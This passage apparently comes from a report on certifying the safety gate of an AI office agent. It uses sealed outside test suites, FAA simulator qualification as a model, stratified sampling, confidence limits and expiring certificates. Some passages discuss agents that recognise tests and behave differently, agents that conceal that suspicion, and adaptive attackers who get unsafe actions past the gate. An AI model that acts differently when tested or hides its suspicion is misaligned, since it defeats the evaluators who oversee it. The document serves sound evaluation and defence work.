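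Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers also list the risks their tests leave out, and found that only about a third did so. Such a list takes an afternoon to write. It would warn the vendor's customers, for example, that no scenario checks whether the agent lies to outsiders.

### Where the scenarios come from

The best source of scenarios is a random sample of tasks from customers' recent logs, as in OpenAI's deployment simulation, because the statistics of random sampling then apply. The sample should cover many offices, since tasks from the same office tend to fail together.

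Customers may refuse to share their logs because they contain salaries and medical notes. The vendor could then select the tasks and run the test inside each customer's systems, taking away only the counts. A vendor with no customers yet could run its gate in the background at a few offices for a month. Until then, it should describe its scenarios as invented and make no claim about a rate in use.

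Logs contain only what has already happened, so the vendor still needs invented scenarios for new kinds of attack. It should report those results separately, because nobody knows how often such attacks will occur, and averaging the results into the overall rate would make that rate meaningless.

Generating scenarios in bulk does not solve this problem. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, experts wrote seven scenarios for each of 16 types of risk, or 112 in all. A language model used these as examples to write the rest of the suite's 1,072 scenarios, and the researchers filtered its output for variety. The suite is far broader than six templates, but it probably contains closer to 112 independent situations than 1,072.

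People outside the company should choose or write the scenarios for the final test and keep them sealed until the gate is frozen. They need to see the claim but not the gate. Zabolotnii's gate passed a test on faults its author devised, then missed many devised by an outsider, which is reason enough to pay for outside scenarios.

After the official run, the vendor can see the scenarios that exposed faults and make repairs. Those scenarios and their close variants then move from certification to the vendor's weekly checks, which can include the original 60 immediately. The next certificate needs new scenarios, and writing them is likely to be the largest recurring cost.

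A vendor can still take sealed suites repeatedly until it passes one by luck. If an inadequate gate has a 5% chance of passing one sealed suite, it has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five. The certifier should therefore record every attempt and print the total on the certificate.

### How a flight simulator gets its approval

Even a task copied from a real log runs in a simulated office, and someone has to check that the simulation is realistic enough. Aviation regulators have checked flight simulators for decades because much depends on their accuracy. According to the FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006), US airlines may do up to 100% of required training, testing and checking in a simulator, depending on its approved level.

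The FAA's *14 CFR Part 60* (2016) requires a flight simulator's operator to submit data that include the manufacturer's recordings from flight tests. Technicians repeat the recorded manoeuvres in the simulator and compare the results. In one test, the engines go from approach power to the power used for abandoning a landing, and nobody corrects the flight path. From 5 seconds before the change until 15 seconds after it, the simulator must stay within 3 knots of the recorded airspeed, 100 feet of the recorded altitude, and 1.5 degrees or 20% of the recorded pitch angle. A pilot qualified on the aircraft also flies the simulator and judges whether it handles like the real one.

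The FAA's approval of a flight simulator names the aircraft, the engines, the tasks it covers and any exceptions. The operator must repeat the measured tests every year and, in the 24 hours before each use, check that the simulator works. After modifying how the simulator flies, the operator must notify the FAA and normally wait 21 days before using it for credit. An operator who moves the simulator to another location, however near, automatically loses the approval. For a new type of aircraft, the FAA can use preliminary data to grant an interim approval, which normally ends after two years.

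A flight simulator's approval is only as reliable as the data behind it, and for a long time the data on stalls were thin. Evaluators checked the speed at which a stall began but paid little attention to how the aircraft handled afterwards. In *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards* (2016), the FAA concluded that poor simulator fidelity may have contributed to several accidents, including American Airlines flight 587 and the 2009 crash of Colgan Air flight 3407. It required any simulator used for full-stall training to model the aircraft to at least 10 degrees beyond the angle at which the wing stalls.

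CAE, a simulator manufacturer, objected that a pilot who starts to recover will lower the angle of attack immediately, so the model doesn't always need to extend 10 degrees beyond the stall. The NTSB pointed out that the Colgan aircraft had gone 13 degrees beyond the stall. The FAA kept the 10-degree minimum, noting that the Colgan aircraft reached its steepest angle only after the pilot had made wrong control inputs for 30 seconds. It estimated that modifying existing simulators would cost $72.7 million, and gave operators until March 2019 to qualify any they used for the new training.

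In some aircraft, test pilots cannot safely collect data deep into a stall. So beyond the stall angle, the FAA accepts wind-tunnel data and engineering analysis, and requires the simulator to show the correct trend rather than meet numerical tolerances. A pilot who has stalled that type of aircraft must also judge the result. The operator must declare the range in which the model is valid. During upset recovery training, a display shows the instructor how far to trust the simulator at each moment.

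| Confidence | Flight simulator | Simulated office |
|---|---|---|
| High | Flight tests back the model | Tasks from real logs, with the tool results recorded at the time |
| Moderate | Wind-tunnel tests or analysis back the model | Familiar tasks, with imitation tools that have passed checks against records |
| Low | The model extrapolates beyond the data | Invented attacks on systems that nobody has recorded |

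*The FAA's three regions of confidence, and possible counterparts for an office suite*

The FAA advises instructors to keep upset training within the upper two regions. Someone certifying an office agent could likewise calculate the failure rate from scenarios in the upper two regions, and use those in the lowest only to look for faults.

FAA approval shows only that a simulator responds like the aircraft, not that a pilot's score in it predicts how well they fly the real one. Offices are also harder to simulate accurately than aircraft, because users and attackers change their habits while aerodynamics stay the same.

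### Qualifying a simulated office

The closest equivalent to the engine-power test is to run an agent whose real behaviour is already on record. Suppose the logs show that the current agent attempted an unsafe action in 90 of 3,000 risky tasks. The vendor decides in advance to accept any count of unsafe attempts between 60 and 135, a factor of 1.5 either way, and then runs the same agent on the same tasks in the simulated office. A count of 30 would mean something in the simulated office makes the agent more cautious, and the vendor would have to find the cause before testing its gate there.

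The vendor should also compare the tasks themselves with real ones. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) presents measures for this under three headings. Validity is the share of synthetic records in which the tool calls and answers accomplish the task. Fidelity is how closely the synthetic records resemble real ones, and diversity is how much they vary.

One fidelity measure compares how often each tool is used in real work and in the suite. It adds up the differences between the two sets of percentages and halves the total. If real routine work is 60% mail, 25% calendar and 15% files, while the suite is 30%, 20% and 50%, the differences are 30, 5 and 35 points, and the distance is 35%. This is the share of the suite's tool calls that would have to switch to another tool to match real work. Other measures compare the number of calls in each task and which tool tends to follow which.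 The researchers also run several agents on both sets of tasks to see whether the success rates and the ranking of the agents agree.

To test the measures, Wang, Maddi and colleagues damaged sets of task records in known ways. When they had a language model replace more of the words in the instructions, fidelity fell but diversity rose. When they duplicated records, both fell. A developer who looked only at diversity would mistake the damage from replacing words for an improvement.

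Another of their experiments resembles the vendor's practice of changing names and amounts. They started with tourism requests that lacked some kinds of attraction and filled the gaps by changing keywords, such as replacing "art" with "sporting". Diversity rose from 0.48 to 0.65, but validity fell from 1.0 to 0.82, partly because later messages in a request for sport might still offer museums or concerts. Having GPT-4o-mini write whole new records worked better, with a diversity of 0.70 and a validity of 0.99.

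The "real" data in these experiments were public benchmarks, so nobody has yet shown that the measures work on private office logs. The measures also concern whether agents complete tasks, and a suite could match an office on all of them while leaving out a rare danger. Agreement in how models rank is particularly weak evidence. Wang, Maddi and colleagues found that the rankings still agreed even when patterns of tool use no longer matched, because the stronger models still beat the weaker ones. They compared only three models, with about one, four and eight billion parameters, which are easy to rank.

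The vendor should make these comparisons separately for routine and risky tasks. A safety suite deliberately includes a larger share of risky tasks than real office work does, so comparing the totals would make a sound suite look unrealistic.

Another check is whether judges can tell which run in a pair is simulated and which is real. With 400 pairs, a judge who is guessing will nearly always score between 45% and 55%. The judges should include people and models from developers other than the one whose model runs the simulation. The pairs should include dangerous tasks, because the scenarios that models recognised as tests in the UK AI Security Institute's study were mainly sabotage scenarios. This check supplements the replay with a known agent but cannot replace it.

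Finally, the vendor should measure how often the agent suspects a test in the suite and in real traffic, comparing similar scenarios, such as simulated and real emails from strangers. If the agent voices suspicion at 3% of the real emails and 15% of the simulated ones, the vendor should leave that kind of scenario out of its rate until it has found the cause. The vendor should also ask the agent afterwards whether it suspected a test, because it may not have said so at the time. An agent might conceal its suspicion both during the task and when asked. No test before release can exclude that, which is one reason to keep monitoring the agent after release.

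### Counting both kinds of mistake

The suite has to count the legitimate work the gate blocks as well as the harm it lets through. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a set of simple rules that check an agent's tool calls. Across 580 scenarios and six models, the rules corrected 19.9% of the agents' failures and wrongly interfered in 0.5% of cases.

How much that low false alarm rate matters depends on how often failures occur. Suppose ten tasks in 1,000 would go wrong without the rules. At those rates, the rules would correct about two of the ten and wrongly interrupt about five of the other 990. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm those two failures would have done.

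The 19.9% figure is probably too favourable, because Naik and colleagues designed the rules after seeing which failures were common in their own benchmark, and they count any failure, such as skipping a necessary tool call, whether or not it was dangerous. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, helped write the scenarios, checked them and judged the results, although at least two people approved each scenario. The judge agreed with human reviewers in 56 of 60 sampled cases, so its true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 97%. With that margin of error, it cannot reliably measure a false alarm rate of half a percent.

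People therefore need to read some of the logs. Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators looking for rare harmful actions to set up the search so that it misses as few as possible, because a person can quickly dismiss false alarms. The vendor's scorer should accordingly flag anything doubtful, and people should read every flagged log. To judge each log, they need the agent's full instructions, every tool call and result, and the scorer's criteria and verdict.

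Harm that the scorer does not flag is the harder problem. If people read 300 unflagged logs and find no harm, up to 1% of the unflagged logs could still contain some, which is twice the rate the customers tolerate. Planting 100 logs with known unsafe actions is a check that takes less work. If the scorer flags 90 of them, the vendor should divide its measured failure rates and their confidence limits by 0.9. This works only if the planted actions are as hard to spot as natural ones, so someone other than the scorer's designer should write them.

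The suite should also run risky scenarios several times. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends repeating a simulation from the same starting point, since the outcome varies from run to run, and rewording the agent's instructions to see whether its behaviour changes. A gate that fails a scenario 20% of the time will pass a single run 80% of the time, but will pass five runs in a row only 33% of the time. Repeats show which scenarios are unstable, but they multiply the computing needed, and running 1,000 scenarios five times adds no new scenarios to the test.

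A better suite would test attacks separately, using an attacker that adapts. Fixed attacks tend to make a defence look stronger than it is, because a real attacker can see why one attempt failed and change the next. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, a language model played a user who adjusted the pressure at each turn, and the agents acted unsafely in 47.1% of runs on average. Those runs lasted at most four turns, but a determined attacker would continue for much longer.

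The vendor could give skilled attackers 50 situations and let them adapt freely. If the attackers got an unsafe action through in three situations on the first attempt, in nine within ten attempts and in 21 within 100, the vendor should publish all three figures, not just the first, and state the number of attempts for each. It should also lock out senders whose requests the gate keeps blocking, since any gate might eventually fail if attackers can keep trying.

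### Sampling for rare failures

If most office work is harmless, a random sample will consist mostly of tasks where little can go wrong. Stratified sampling divides the work into groups, tests each group separately, and weights the results by each group's share of real use. Suppose 99% of the tasks in the logs are routine and 1% are risky, for instance because they involve a message from a stranger or a confidential file. The vendor runs 1,000 of each, then weights the routine results by 99% and the risky results by 1%.

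| | Share of real use | Trials | Failures | Failure rate | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work | 99% | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Risky work | 1% | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 0.02% |

*A stratified test of the gate*

The overall estimate is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 0.02%. A random sample of 2,000 tasks would have included only about 20 risky ones. If the true failure rate is 0.02%, that sample would have had a 67% chance of containing no failures, and the vendor would not have learned that its gate fails on one risky task in 50.

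However, the estimate of 0.02% is much less certain than it looks. By the rule of three, 1,000 routine trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. Because nearly all of the work is routine, this uncertainty alone means the overall rate could be about 0.3%, 15 times the estimate. If the vendor allows for uncertainty in both groups, with a 2.5% chance of error in each, the upper limit is about 0.4%.

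To lower this limit, the vendor has to run more trials of routine tasks, because more trials of risky ones would hardly change it. With 5,300 routine trials and still no failures, the overall limit would fall to 0.1%. Alternatively, the vendor could make harm impossible in some routine tasks, for example by giving the agent read-only access when it only has to summarise a document.

The result depends on how the vendor sorts tasks, so the vendor should fix the sorting rule before the test and apply it to both the logs and the suite. The rule can use only what is known at the start of a task, because a routine request may turn risky halfway through. The shares of routine and risky work can also change. If risky work rose to 3% of the total, the estimate would triple to 0.06%, even though the gate was no worse.

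### Checking the forecast, and allowing for its error

To connect the gate's simulated result with real use, the vendor should publish a forecast before release, such as two unsafe actions per 10,000 tasks with a limit of ten, and then check it against what happens. The vendor should run the same scorer on a random sample of real tasks rather than rely on complaints, and have people check what the scorer flags. If 40 offices produce 120,000 tasks in a month, a correct forecast implies about 24 unsafe actions. If the vendor estimates 60 from its sample, that is 2.5 times the forecast.

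Few vendors will want to publish such a ratio. A certifier could require it for renewal and publish the ratios without naming customers. It could also test whether gates with better suite scores do better in offices, though it would need results for about 30 gates to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. The suite would also need scenarios hard enough that some gates fail them.

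Until forecasts have a good record, a certifier needs to allow for their error. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in simulation by a safety factor, n, to estimate the rate in use. They advise a small n for a well-validated simulation of a constrained setting and a larger one for a complex setting.

The idea is sensible, but multiplying the observed failure rate doesn't work when there are no failures, because the result is always zero. The certifier should multiply the upper limit on that rate instead. It should also justify its choice of n, because otherwise n is a guess and a vendor will argue for a small value.

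Past forecasts can justify the choice of factor. Suppose a certifier has compared simulated and real rates for 19 earlier gates, and the real rate was never more than four times the simulated one. If the next gate is like those 19, all 20 are equally likely to have the largest ratio, so the chance that the new gate's ratio exceeds four is at most 1 in 20. A factor of 4 is then defensible at the usual 95% level. With only four earlier gates, the chance that the factor is too small could be as high as 1 in 5.

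The factor of four changes the verdict on the vendor's gate after the first 2,000 trials. It raises the limit from 0.4% to 1.6%, above the tolerated 0.5%, so the gate fails instead of passing. After the additional routine trials, the factor raises the limit from 0.1% to 0.4%, and the gate still passes.

The weak point is the assumption that the next gate is like the earlier ones. A new underlying model or an unfamiliar kind of failure could make that assumption false. OpenAI's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have needed a correction factor of about 21, far more than most of the others. Certifiers should therefore keep separate records for different kinds of failure. No factor can correct for a danger that the suite left out, because the simulated rate doesn't include it. A new certification scheme has no past record, so it should certify only what happened in the simulation.

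### A limited certificate

A certificate also needs an expiry date. Yearly tests may suit a simulator of an aircraft that rarely changes, but office agents, their users and their attackers change much faster. Ninety days is a reasonable starting point and matches the quarterly attack tests AIUC-1 already requires. Small vendors may object to the cost of a new sealed suite every quarter. Vendors could share that cost by funding a common pool of scenarios held by the certifier, provided the certifier retires each scenario once any vendor has seen it.

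The certificate should end early after any change on AIUC's list, such as a new model version or another tool. It should also end if the agent moves to different software, much as a flight simulator loses its approval when it is moved. The same should happen if the share of risky work rises above about 1.8%, because the gate's adjusted limit would then exceed the tolerated 0.5%.

Results from real use should also count. Suppose people read 1,000 randomly chosen real tasks each month, which takes about 50 hours at three minutes each. If the forecast of 0.02% is right, they will find three or more unsafe actions in only about one month in 900, so finding three or more should trigger an investigation. If the true rate is at the certified limit of 0.4%, they will find nine or more in about 2% of months, so finding nine or more is good evidence that the gate is over its limit.

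For the rebuilt suite, the certificate might read as follows. The gate wrongly blocked 26 routine tasks, and this was the vendor's second attempt.

> This certificate covers version 4 of the gate, used with the agent model, software, tools, permissions and standing instructions listed in the annex. It applies to office work with mail, calendars, internal messages and shared files, but not to payments, deletions or files sent outside the company, which a person must approve. Outside authors selected the test tasks from customers' logs and kept them sealed until the test. The simulated office had passed the checks described in the annex. The vendor had failed one earlier test. In this test, the gate let through unsafe actions in 0 of 5,300 routine tasks and 20 of 1,000 risky ones, and wrongly blocked 26 of the routine tasks. If risky tasks make up 1% of the work, the estimated rate of unsafe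 actions is 2 per 10,000 tasks, with an upper limit of 10. The certifier multiplies that limit by four to allow for past differences between simulation and use, and so expects no more than 40 per 10,000, excluding determined attacks. In a separate test, attackers who adapted to the gate's responses succeeded in 3 of 50 situations at the first attempt, 9 within ten attempts and 21 within 100. The certificate expires after 90 days. It becomes void sooner if anyone changes an item listed in the annex, if risky tasks exceed 1.5% of the work, if the vendor sees the sealed tasks before a test, if the monthly review of 1,000 real tasks stops, or if that review finds nine or more unsafe actions. Three or more unsafe actions in a review require an investigation within a week.
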